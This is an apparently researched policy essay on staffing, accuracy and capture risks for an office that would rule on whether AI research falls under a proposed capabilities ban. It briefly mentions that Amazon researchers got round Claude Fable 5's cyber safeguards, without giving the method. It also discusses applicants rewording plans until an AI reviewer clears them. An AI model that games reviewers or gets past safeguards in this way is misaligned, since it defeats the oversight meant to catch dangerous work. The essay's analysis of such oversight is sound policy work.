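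Training on past rulings helped Llama a great deal, since the untrained model got only about a fifth of the six-digit codes right. Written instructions helped less. When Yang and colleagues gave three agents the decision rules that human experts follow, one agent's score rose by less than two percentage points, one stayed the same and one fell by three points.

Zhang and colleagues tried to solve this by controlling which rules the model gets and when. Their system extracts a product's features, finds about 40 possible headings, and narrows them to three after reading the relevant legal notes. It then quotes the notes that support its answer. One product was a self-adhesive plastic film for phone screens. A model that classifies it in one step often puts it under "other articles of plastics", but the tariff has a heading for self-adhesive plastic film, and a specific heading takes priority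 over a general one. A request under MIRI's narrower wording would need similar reasoning about whether the exemption for medical diagnosis applies to a general-purpose method.

The 64.2 per cent may also understate the system's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had a second language model and then a human expert examine all 226 cases where the system disagreed with the official answer. They judged that the system had the better argument in 96, was wrong in 34, and had reached a defensible answer to a borderline question in 83. The remaining 13 had faulty descriptions or labels. Zhang and colleagues put the corrected accuracy at 85.8 per cent, although adding the 96 and the 13 to the original correct answers gives 81.5 per cent. The audit may also overstate the accuracy, because nobody rechecked the cases where the system agreed with the official answer.

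The experts seem to disagree. When Yang and colleagues had another senior expert recheck a tenth of their answers, the expert disputed only 2 per cent, but Zhang's audit found the system's answer better than the benchmark's for 15 per cent of all products. If an office trained a model on its own past rulings, the model would also learn any mistakes in them.

A ruling office would choose among only a handful of answers, which is easier than choosing among thousands of tariff codes. But its task would be harder in other ways, because it would start with no past rulings and many of its decisions would depend on forecasts. Applicants could also run their drafts through a similar model and reword them until the model cleared the project. These tests didn't include that problem, because their product descriptions were merely untidy.

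Even a fairly accurate system could clear some dangerous work. Suppose 400 requests arrive in a month, the ban covers 20 of them, and the system misjudges 5 per cent of both the banned and the permitted requests, close to the share of clear errors in Zhang's audit. It would send 38 requests to human reviewers, a load seven reviewers could handle, and clear the other 362, including one that the ban covers. Over a year, it would clear about 12 banned projects.

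A right of appeal to a human would protect applicants whom the system wrongly flagged, but nobody would appeal a mistaken clearance, so the office would have to find those mistakes itself. It could audit a random quarter of the clearances, the maximum share in the American pathogen policy. This would take about 17 more reviewers and catch perhaps three of the 12 mistaken clearances. It would also be safer to treat the system's clearances as provisional until a human had checked them, at least for projects that plan to publish a new training method.

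AI would be less risky in a supporting role, with a human still deciding every request. It could check a request for missing facts before the applicant files it, which might prevent many of the rejections seen at the FDA. It could also find similar rulings and draft the reasons for each possible answer. In Zhang's test, the official six-digit code was among the system's top three suggestions 78 per cent of the time, so a human might often be able to choose from a short list. If this cut the average handling time from 20 hours to eight, the office would need about 32 reviewers instead of 81.

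With these measures, an office might aim to confirm exemptions on the same day, answer simple requests within ten working days and decide difficult ones within 60 days. Nobody has tested such targets for AI research. Difficult requests would probably take weeks however many people the office hired, because applicants might first have to run new pilots at several model sizes.

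## Whether reviewers can tell which research raises capabilities

Quick rulings are useful only if most are right. Under MIRI's narrower wording, the office would have to predict how much a method would improve general-purpose AI before anyone had run the experiments. Nobody appears to have tested reviewers on exactly that task, but several research groups have measured how well people and language models predict the results of AI experiments.

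### Forecasting which ideas will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, removed the results, and asked which idea had done better on a set of standard tests. They recruited 25 researchers in language processing to judge 45 difficult pairs. Five people judged each pair and spent about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45, no better than chance. The researchers also barely agreed with each other. Individual answers matched the majority 75 per cent of the time, compared with the 69 per cent expected if all five had flipped coins.

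Reviewers at a ruling office would have hours instead of nine minutes, and they could question the applicant. Even so, most of these experts had published on the topic they were judging, so a publication record may not be a good way to choose reviewers.

Wen and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, and 77 per cent of a larger set of 1,585. Untrained models did no better than chance. The trained system got 21 out of 33 right on unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen before. Guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

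A specialised model may also lose its advantage outside its own field. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model that judged 77 per cent of 869 pairs of language-processing ideas correctly, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-5. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, both scored about 46 per cent. Guessing would score about 25 per cent, because a model had to pick the right idea in both orders. This is a problem for a ban that also covers unfamiliar approaches to AI, because an office would have few past examples of them to train a model on.

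Newer general-purpose models do better without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to predict how 269 changes would affect scores on eight small data-science tasks. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82 per cent of the time about whether the score would rise or fall. The study did not compare the models with people.

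A ruling office would care more about the size of an effect than its direction, and Opus 5.5 was worse at predicting size. Bansal and colleagues measured effects in units of the typical spread of results on each task. When a change improved the score by two units, the model had predicted about 1.2 on average. The office could not fix this by scaling the forecasts up, because the same figures imply that changes predicted to gain one unit gained only about 0.8. The model could not tell in advance which changes would have large effects. The models that proposed the changes also misjudged their effects. When Bansal and colleagues asked them for changes that would make a score worse, between 15 and 27 per cent of the changes improved it.

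Access to past results makes it much easier to predict which changes will improve an AI system. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, had a model rank untested changes to AI systems by expected benefit. The correlation between its rankings and the real results averaged 0.51, where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.77 when the model could read records of earlier experiments on the same system. In one set of tests, the weakest of 13 models did better with records than the strongest did without them. An office that could read laboratories' experiment logs, including unpublished failures, might therefore forecast much better than one relying on papers. The pretraining experiments used models with under 200 million parameters, so they provide little evidence about gains that appear only at scale.

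Other results are less encouraging. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, collected forecasts from six models for 415 experiments that the models had proposed. The forecasts beat a simple base rate, but Kanke could not show that a model's top choice was better than the first experiment it wrote down. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested models on 1,173 experiments and found that their forecasts closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible forecast. If the trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of the gap by late 2030. But when Jaffe and Sherburn had a model check 540 of the study's AI-designed solutions, it found none with a truly new component. Skill at forecasting how known techniques will combine may therefore not extend to a breakthrough like the transformer.

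Human experts may be better than AI models at recognising when they cannot predict a result. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test on experiments in the natural sciences, experts were right about 20 per cent of the time overall, similar to the models. But experts were right 80 per cent of the time on the questions they considered most predictable and 5 per cent of the time on those they considered least predictable. The models' ratings of predictability did not track their accuracy in this way. A ruling office should ask reviewers how confident they are, and should hesitate to ban a project if the reviewer admits to guessing.

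### When two committees judge the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent a sample of papers to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23 per cent (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Committees deciding at random would have disagreed on 35 per cent. In 2021, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

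Disagreement limits how accurate reviewers can be. If every paper had a right answer, one of the two committees was wrong each time they disagreed, so their average accuracy in 2021 was at most 88.5 per cent. But committees can agree without being accurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by counting the references.

Among the accepted 2014 papers, reviewers' scores had no correlation with the number of citations seven years later, but among rejected papers they had some. The reviewers could recognise weak work but could not predict which good papers would matter. A ruling office would have to make that harder prediction from a research plan instead of a finished paper.

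The conference's ethics flags are closer to a judgement about danger. In 2021 one committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees still agreed on 96 per cent of the papers, because both left most of them unflagged. An office that published only its overall agreement rate could look consistent even if its panels disagreed about nearly every project that either of them flagged. The comparison is imperfect because ethics flags cover much more than dangerous capabilities, and Beygelzimer and colleagues say reviewers were unsure what to flag. Reviewers might agree more often if they were applying a ban with clear definitions.

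The office could repeat this experiment by sending a tenth of its requests to two panels, which would take about eight reviewers on top of the 81 estimated earlier. To measure accuracy, it would also need cases with known answers. Famous methods would not work as test cases because reviewers would recognise them, but laboratories' unpublished successes and failures might.

### Why most flagged projects could be harmless

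Suppose an office receives 1,000 requests, that 50 of the projects would advance capabilities, and that reviewers judge both kinds of project correctly 80 per cent of the time. That is about how often Opus 5.5 got the direction right on its much easier task. The reviewers would catch 40 of the 50 projects and miss 10. They would also wrongly flag a fifth of the other 950, or 190. Only 40 of the 230 flagged projects, about 17 per cent, would advance capabilities.

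| Accuracy on both kinds | Dangerous projects caught | Missed | Harmless projects flagged | Share of flagged projects that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 190 | 17% |
| 90% | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 84% |

If 50 of 1,000 projects were dangerous, reviewers who were right 80 per cent of the time would catch 40 of them and wrongly flag 190 harmless ones. Even reviewers who were right 95 per cent of the time would wrongly flag as many projects as they correctly caught. If a second panel reviewed the projects flagged by the first group, was also 80 per cent accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 32 dangerous projects and 38 harmless ones again. The dangerous share of flagged projects would rise from 17 to 46 per cent, but the number of dangerous projects missed would rise from 10 to 18. In practice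 the panels would probably share some mistakes, since they would have read the same plan and literature.

Whether to refuse a flagged project depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let M be the harm from missing a dangerous project and F the harm from stopping a harmless one. If p is the probability that a project is dangerous, refusing it makes sense when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

If reviewers are 80 per cent accurate, refusing all 230 flagged projects stops 40 dangerous ones and 190 harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if M is more than 4.75 times F. Also refusing the other 770 would stop 10 more dangerous projects and 760 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if M is more than 76 times F. The reviewers' opinions should therefore affect the outcome only if the ratio of M to F is between 4.75 and 76. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near might put the ratio below 4.75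 and clear every project, while someone who expects superintelligence to cause human extinction might put it above 76 and refuse them all. However, a single missed project would more likely bring superintelligence closer by weeks or months than create it.

Reviewers can also become stricter or more lenient without becoming more accurate. In a standard statistical model of such judgements, the 80 per cent figures are the best balance when M is 19 times F. If M were only 10 times F, the same reviewers should demand stronger evidence before flagging a project, and would catch 34 dangerous projects and wrongly flag 105. If M were 100 times F, they should accept weaker evidence, and would catch 48 and wrongly flag about 530. Elected governments should choose the ratio and publish it, because otherwise each reviewer will apply their own.

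The office can also reduce F by imposing conditions instead of refusing. Making the imaging group wait 60 days before publishing does far less harm than stopping its project, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it. Refusal should require much stronger evidence than a single flag.

### The bird flu papers

Even experts who have the finished results can change their minds about how dangerous the research is. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish the papers.

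That December the government announced that the board had unanimously advised publishing the general conclusions but withholding the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board thought the potential harm from misuse was too great. At the end of March 2012 it considered revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions. Both papers appeared within three months.

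The board gave several reasons. It no longer thought the papers would immediately enable someone to cause harm, and it had heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets did not die when they caught his virus through the air, and officials had found no practical way to share the details only with people who needed them. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the meeting had been one-sided.

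Some of this was a sensible response to new facts, but a third of the board still disagreed with the majority about Fouchier's paper after seeing the same evidence. It is also unclear which decision was right. Nobody is known to have misused the papers, but misuse was unlikely in any given year, so that would probably be true even if publishing them had been a mistake.

The order of the two decisions mattered because nobody could have undone publication. A ruling office that is unsure has the same reason to start with a temporary restriction, provided it sets a date to reconsider it.

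### Who could serve

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors listed for six families of models, then raised the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic that publish too little to count. They think only hundreds of these people are critical to frontier development. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said the number of people he would trust with an enormous computing budget was "sub-150". An office with 81 reviewers would need less than 2 per cent of the 5,000 staff, but more than half as many people as Luan would trust.

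Most requests would not need someone from that group, and money should not be a serious obstacle. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and valued their time at $119 an hour. At that rate, the 8,400 hours of review a month estimated earlier would cost about $12 million a year. A ban would also put many qualified people out of work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Jobs at a ruling office could serve a similar purpose.

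Former laboratory staff would know which ideas had failed inside companies and which small results had held up at scale. Their knowledge would normally go out of date within a year or two, but would stay current longer if a ban slowed the field. However, many would still own shares in their old employers, and some might resent the ban.

Academics have fewer of those ties but usually have less experience with large training runs. They would also have to stop working on research close to the confidential requests they had read, which could discourage the most active researchers from serving.

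Rotating panels would bring in fresh knowledge and make it harder for any group to dominate the office. But every reviewer would leave having read many borderline ideas. With two-year terms, 81 posts would expose 405 people to such ideas over a decade, possibly more people than are now critical to frontier development. The office could limit the spread by giving a permanent core of reviewers longer terms and showing outside specialists only the parts of a request they need. All candidates could first take a forecasting test like Wen and colleagues', using unpublished results.

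### When the reviewer is itself a dangerous capability

AI reviewers would ease the shortage. The risk that applicants would gain by having the office's model write their plans looks minor, because Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models favour their own ideas. The more serious objection is that if a model can predict which ideas will work, a laboratory can also use it to choose which experiments to run.

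There is direct evidence that models can help pick which experiments to run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) let an AI research agent generate 15 possible next steps at a time and used a second model to choose which one to run. With this help, the agent matched its usual 24-hour result in about 15 hours. Wang and colleagues found that the best improvement an agent found in 24 experiments was 16 per cent larger when it had help from a forecasting model given past records. Such a model would be especially useful to someone evading a ban, because each experiment they skipped would be one less chance of being caught.

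The objection is weaker for models that are already public. Foster and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, without training it further, and an office that did the same would add little danger. But the best way to improve the model's forecasts would be to give it laboratories' confidential records, and the resulting system could be a better guide to frontier research than any developer has. Building it might count as Restricted Research under MIRI's draft. An office that built such a system would need to keep the model and the records on isolated machines, log every query, and never show applicants the numerical forecasts.

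Rulings would still leak some information, whether they came from a person or a model. If the office bans a method because it expects a large gain, the applicant learns that the method probably works. Someone with 15 untested variants could submit them all and secretly pursue the ones the office refused. The office could make this harder by ruling on closely related variants together and refusing the whole group if any one looked too dangerous.

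## How companies, states and agencies could capture the process

Reviewers who can forecast well may still have reasons to ignore their forecasts. A review process is captured when it comes to serve the people it regulates, or one agency or state, instead of its stated purpose. A captured office's mistakes mostly favour the same company, country or agency, whereas an honest office wrongly clears some projects and wrongly stops others, whoever files them. A single ruling rarely reveals capture, because officials can defend almost any answer to a borderline question.

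### Reviewers who come from the companies

Many of the best-qualified reviewers would come from AI companies and might hope to return. Patent examiners, who also decide whether technical applications meet a legal test, provide some evidence of how such hopes affect decisions. Tabakovic and Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), found that US examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also lenient towards other firms they might have hoped to join, so the effect can arise without any agreement between examiner and firm.

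The office could bar reviewers from joining an applicant for two years after handling its requests. That would weaken the temptation to favor a possible future employer, but it would also make 81 posts harder to fill from a small pool of experts.

Old employment contracts could influence reviewers too. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that staff at Google DeepMind in London are protesting against a non-disparagement clause that many of them signed to get their jobs. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, but that the older contracts remain in dispute. Although it is doubtful that Google could enforce the clause, a reviewer who had signed it might still hesitate to write a damaging assessment of a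 Google project. The office could refuse to accept a company's requests until the company waived such clauses for reviewers.

Mixed panels are the usual remedy for individual bias, but a small panel gives only modest protection. Suppose three reviewers vote on a dangerous project, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being right. The majority will wrongly clear the project about 10 per cent of the time. If one of the three always votes to clear, the figure rises to 36 per cent. With five reviewers, one such member raises it from about 6 to 18 per cent. A member who always votes to refuse, perhaps a security official, raises the chance of wrongly blocking a harmless project by the same amount.

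Strict recusal would leave too few reviewers. Suppose 60 of the 81 reviewers had worked for one of five large companies, 12 from each. Excluding an applicant's former employees would leave 69 reviewers. Also excluding its competitors' former employees, who might want to hurt a rival or learn its methods, would leave 21. If the five companies filed 60 per cent of the 422 monthly requests, the office would need 49 reviewers for those alone. It could instead always exclude the applicant's former employees and allow at most one former employee of a competitor on each panel.

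### Applicants who keep coming back

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether governments could regulate AI as they regulate medicines, by requiring tests and withholding approval until they see the results. Drug companies depend on a stream of new products for their profits, so they have a strong incentive to behave well in front of the regulator. A good reputation can improve their chances of approval and shorten the wait.

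Frequent applicants would have a reason to be honest with a ruling office, because a company that files 50 requests a year has more to lose from hiding a method's wider uses than someone who files once. But the company would also learn which arguments persuade which reviewers. Drug companies have departments for dealing with regulators, and a doctoral student seeking a ruling would have no comparable help. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may only be feasible if an industry has few enough firms for officials to watch. But each firm in such an industry would also have more influence over the office.

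Large companies might receive faster or more lenient treatment because their applications are better, so such treatment would not prove capture. The office could test for favouritism by giving a second panel the same requests without the applicants' names. Reviewers would sometimes guess the applicant from the hardware or the writing, but probably less often for borderline projects that use ordinary equipment.

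### When safety and commercial motives point the same way

AI companies already review their own research before publication, and outsiders often can't tell why a company holds a paper back. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had tightened its vetting to protect its competitive edge (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). The new policies included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025)).

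Researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The motive for withholding the first looks commercial. The motive for withholding the second is less clear, since it could have been to avoid helping attackers, to avoid a quarrel with a rival, or both. All three accounts rely on the same newspaper report, so they do not confirm one another.

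A ruling office would give companies an excuse for delays they already wanted. A company whose products already used a method might even profit if the office ruled further work on it Banned, because competitors would be stopped from catching up. The office should therefore ask applicants what they already use or have discovered, and whether they would gain from a restriction. It could also publish the length of any delay it imposes, so that companies could not blame it for longer ones.

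Review boards inside companies are vulnerable to reorganisation. Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which has raised fears for the team's independence and its access to research (Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*). The move may be harmless, but it shows that a company can change whom its reviewers answer to without changing any rule they apply. If a ban relied on company boards, the law would need to specify whom they report to.

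### Complaints from rivals

Companies could also use the office against each other by reporting a competitor's project as dangerous. A dispute in June 2026 shows how quickly officials can act on a company's warning, although it concerned finished models rather than research.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). The next day the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic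 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It also argued that the flaw was narrow and that the technique could affect other companies' models. In a statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, it said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

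None of this shows that Amazon meant to harm a competitor, and as a major investor in Anthropic, it stood to lose from the order. The government's motives are also open to dispute, because Anthropic was already suing it over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist the company. Written reasons would have let outsiders check whether officials would treat the same flaw in another company's model the same way. A ruling office could record who made each complaint and what they stood to gain, give the accused researchers a chance to reply, and let any emergency order lapse after 14 days unless the office had issued written reasons.

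### Who asks, and who withdraws

Applicants can distort the record without influencing any official, by choosing what to ask and when to withdraw. Taxpayers in the United States can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a binding ruling on a planned transaction, and Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, investigated why so few do. The IRS issued 5,782 such rulings in 1981 and 1,436 in 2007. In 2007 taxpayers also filed 30,869 court cases and 79,479 internal appeals. The comparison is rough, since many disputes depend on facts that no ruling could settle in advance. But cost does not seem to explain the gap, because rulings were already fairly rare when the IRS issued them free of charge.

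Givati's explanation is that asking for a ruling is usually a bad strategy. An individual tax return had about a 1 per cent chance of being audited in 2007, while a request guarantees that an official will examine the transaction. Large companies are audited far more often, but the auditor may still miss the doubtful point. The staff who write rulings are also more expert than local auditors. Taxpayers prefer less expert officials because they can keep quiet about mistakes in their favour and appeal against the others.

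A simple calculation shows when an AI researcher would face the same temptation. Let V be what the project is worth to the researcher, P the penalty for doing banned work, and d the chance of getting caught. If the ban covers the project, asking costs the researcher V, because the office will refuse it. Going ahead without asking costs V + P, but only if the authorities find out. Ignoring the time and expense of a request, asking pays when

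d × (V + P) > V

Givati argues that taxpayers with a defensible reading of the law face no real risk of a penalty, so P is close to zero and asking is almost never worthwhile. Under a criminal ban, P could be very large. If it were nine times V, asking would be worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeded 10 per cent. If the chance were 1 per cent, P would have to be more than 99 times V. People who expect inspectors to find them would therefore ask if penalties were heavy, but someone with eight chips in a back room perhaps would not. The calculation leaves out the many researchers who would ask because they wanted to obey the law.

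Withdrawals remove many of the likely refusals from the public record. In an average year from 2002 to 2006, the IRS received 1,652 requests and published 1,332 rulings, and applicants withdrew the other 320 requests. An official usually tells applicants within 21 days which way the ruling is likely to go, if that is already clear, and those who expect a refusal commonly withdraw. If all 320 would have been refused and every published ruling was favourable, the public record would show an approval rate of 100 per cent when the true rate was 81 per cent. The real distortion is probably smaller, because some applicants withdraw for other reasons.

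At the same rate, 5,000 AI requests a year would produce about 970 withdrawals. Researchers who read the published rulings would overestimate how permissive the office was, and any AI model the office trained on them would have the same bias. A company could make this bias worse by filing its most innocent project first and citing the answer in support of a riskier one. Publishing rulings could also make the office somewhat stricter. Givati argues that the IRS is more reluctant to accept a generous reading in a ruling than in an audit, because other taxpayers will see the ruling and rely on it.

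When a taxpayer withdraws a request for a ruling, the IRS passes its tentative view to the officials who would examine the taxpayer's return. If an AI ruling office passed its tentative views to prosecutors, it would deter the cautious researchers it most wants to hear from. It could instead keep its own log of withdrawn requests, publish the number of requests and its tentative answers without names, and give prosecutors a file only if they had separate evidence that the work had gone ahead. Anyone who later submitted a similar project would have to disclose their earlier request.

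### Shopping for the laxest office

If each country had its own ruling office, applicants could take a request to whichever one was most likely to approve it. A dangerous project could then be cleared even if no office were corrupt. Suppose each office had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly clearing the project, independently of the others. An applicant who could try five offices would have a 67 per cent chance of at least one clearance, and with ten offices the chance would be 89 per cent.

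Governments might also compete to be lenient. Carpenter and Ezell warn that places with cheaper requirements could attract laboratories and computing infrastructure from abroad. They also give drug approval as a counterexample. European countries long had weaker standards than the United States, but European standards rose towards the American ones rather than lowering them, and many observers now consider European rules stricter. Drug regulators had a reason to raise their standards, because a country that approves a bad drug harms its own patients. That incentive is weaker for dangerous AI research, because the country that clears it would keep the jobs while other countries shared the risk.

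The European Union's customs system shows one way to limit shopping for favorable rulings. A tariff ruling from one member state binds customs officials in all of them, so importers have more reason to seek out a lenient office. European officials call this practice "BTI shopping", after the rulings' formal name, binding tariff information. Importers must therefore apply in the country where they are established or where they will use the ruling, and must disclose related applications. The rulings go into a shared database and also bind the importer, who cannot discard an unwelcome ruling and seek a better one.

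Tax rulings show what can happen when national offices decide in secret. In 2014 journalists published leaked rulings in which Luxembourg had approved the tax arrangements of more than 300 companies. The European Commission argued in several cases that a ruling had given one company an advantage that amounted to illegal state aid. It ordered the government to recover the unpaid tax, but courts overturned most of the best-known orders.

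| Company and country | Commission's order | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Starbucks, Netherlands | €20–30 million (2015) | Annulled, 2019 |
| Fiat, Luxembourg | €20–30 million (2015) | Annulled, 2022 |
| Apple, Ireland | Up to €13 billion (2016) | Upheld, 2024 |
| Amazon, Luxembourg | About €250 million (2017) | Annulled, 2023 |
| Engie, Luxembourg | About €120 million (2018) | Annulled, 2023 |

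In the Luxembourg cases the judges objected mainly to how the Commission had interpreted national tax law, so the annulments do not show that the rulings were good policy. The Apple case shows the risk of relying on later correction. Ireland issued the first of the disputed rulings in 1991, and the final judgment came 33 years later. Ireland could still collect the money, but nobody could recall an algorithm that had circulated for that long.

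Since 2017, EU governments have automatically exchanged information about their cross-border tax rulings. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, questions whether even compulsory publication of advance tax rulings would be enough, or whether governments should abolish them. It expects much less abuse when two or more countries negotiate a ruling together. For AI, national offices could handle easy requests and send any project that planned to publish a new training method to a joint panel. MIRI's single international division would more directly prevent applicants from shopping between countries for a favorable ruling, but anyone who captured it would control rulings everywhere.

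### Security agencies

A security agency is more likely to push an office towards refusing too much. Its officials can expect blame if they allow a dangerous project, but hardly anyone will notice a useful discovery that never happened. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, had another reason to favour restrictions when academics began publishing important work on cryptography in the 1970s. Better public codes would protect Americans, but they would also make foreign messages harder to read.

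The NSA's involvement began when one of its employees unofficially told an engineers' association that a conference presentation by Stanford researchers, including Martin Hellman, could break export-control law, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In the summer of 1980 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wrote to the National Science Foundation about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA encryption. The NSA had concluded that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and it proposed that both men contact it directly about funding, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

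The NSA also sought and obtained an agreement to review cryptography articles before publication, according to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*. The arrangement was voluntary, so it gave the agency influence but not the legal power to block publication. Researchers who depended on the agency's funding, however, would have found the arrangement harder to ignore. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences review concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill science and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security.

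The agency may have had good evidence that it could not share, but outsiders could not tell. The same problem would arise if an intelligence service urged a ruling office to ban a method that it wanted for its own use. The office could accept evidence from such agencies without giving them a vote. Reviewers with security clearance could examine the evidence and write a public summary of the reasons. A refusal based on secret evidence could expire after a year unless a new panel renewed it.

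### Rulings as favours between states

Scher and colleagues expect that other states with significant power or leverage over AI may join the United States and China on the Executive Council in MIRI's draft. They want to keep the council small because an agreement is easier to adjust when fewer parties have to consent.

Trading favours would be easy on a council with only two members. Suppose an American company wants clearance for a new chip design and a Chinese laboratory wants clearance for a training method. If each government values its own project more than it fears the other's, both gain by approving both projects. Other countries would share the risk but have no vote. Either government could also block a harmless project to gain leverage in an unrelated trade dispute. These are inferences from how the council would work, and a shared fear of superintelligence might make both governments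 more careful.

A larger council would make private deals harder, but it would also slow decisions and include more governments that might ask for favours. It would be better if the council could change the general rules but had no role in individual rulings. If the two governments insisted on a veto, the rules could require them to explain each use of it in writing to every member state. The office could also publish clearance rates by country. A sudden change in a country's rate after a summit would deserve an explanation, though a difference between countries would not prove favouritism, since their researchers might propose different work.

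### Catching capture after it starts

Sending a random sample of requests to a second panel would help detect bias, but slowly. Suppose an honest reviewer disagrees with the second panel 23 per cent of the time, the rate at which the NeurIPS committees disagreed in 2021, and a biased reviewer disagrees 40 per cent of the time. The office would need about 42 double-reviewed cases per reviewer to have an 80 per cent chance of catching a biased one, with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an honest one. Each of the 81 reviewers would handle about 62 requests a year. If the office re-examined a tenth of each reviewer's requests, collecting 42 cases would take nearly seven years, much longer than a reviewer's two-year term.

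The test works faster on groups of reviewers. If eight reviewers had worked for the same company and shared the same bias, the office would have enough cases for the test in about ten months. Reviewers would have to disclose their past employers and investments so that the office knew which rulings to compare, though disclosure alone wouldn't change how anyone votes. Former company staff may also disagree with the second panel because they know things it does not, so the office would have to read the disputed cases before accusing anyone.

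Random checks would also leave most mistaken clearances in place. A public advocate could appeal against them. Since 2015, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears government requests for surveillance in secret, has similarly been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side when a case raises a new legal question. An advocate at a ruling office would need access to the confidential files and the power to challenge refusals as well as clearances, because security agencies may push for too many refusals.

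An advocate who appealed everything would add to delays. A limit of 100 appeals a year, about 2 per cent of the expected requests, would force the advocate to choose the most important cases. Companies and governments would have an interest in who got the job, so the advocate should serve a fixed term, during which neither the office nor the council could dismiss the advocate or cut the advocate's budget.

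## How rulings would become precedent

Most clearances would stand even with a diligent advocate, and later applicants would cite them. Existing systems differ on whether applicants can use rulings issued to others. A US importer may cite someone else's customs ruling to support its case, but a US taxpayer may not do the same with a tax ruling. If rulings applied to similar projects, the office would answer fewer repeat questions and researchers could predict its answers. But one mistaken clearance could then let through every similar project.

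### US customs rulings

The duty on an import depends on its tariff code, and an importer can ask US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) for a ruling before the goods arrive. The regulations in eCFR's *Administrative Rulings* require the question to concern a specific planned transaction in which the applicant has a direct interest. CBP does not answer hypothetical questions, and spoken advice from its staff does not bind it. The applicant writes a letter giving all the relevant facts, such as the article's main use and the weight and value of each material in it, and encloses a sample where possible. An applicant who wants a particular answer must argue for it and cite authority. The letter must also disclose whether any customs office has considered the same transaction.

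The regulations set no deadline. In 2021 CBP said its classification specialists generally replied within 30 calendar days. Harder questions go to headquarters, where, according to Tandom, a company that sells customs tools, 90 days is a realistic minimum and complex matters take 6 to 12 months. CBP's *Supporting Statement Administrative Rulings* (2025) projects 3,628 requests a year outside headquarters, 262 at headquarters and 100 appeals, and allows 46 staff hours for each. The earlier estimate for an AI office assumed 20 hours per request. At 46 hours, the same 422 requests a month would need about 187 reviewers instead of 81.

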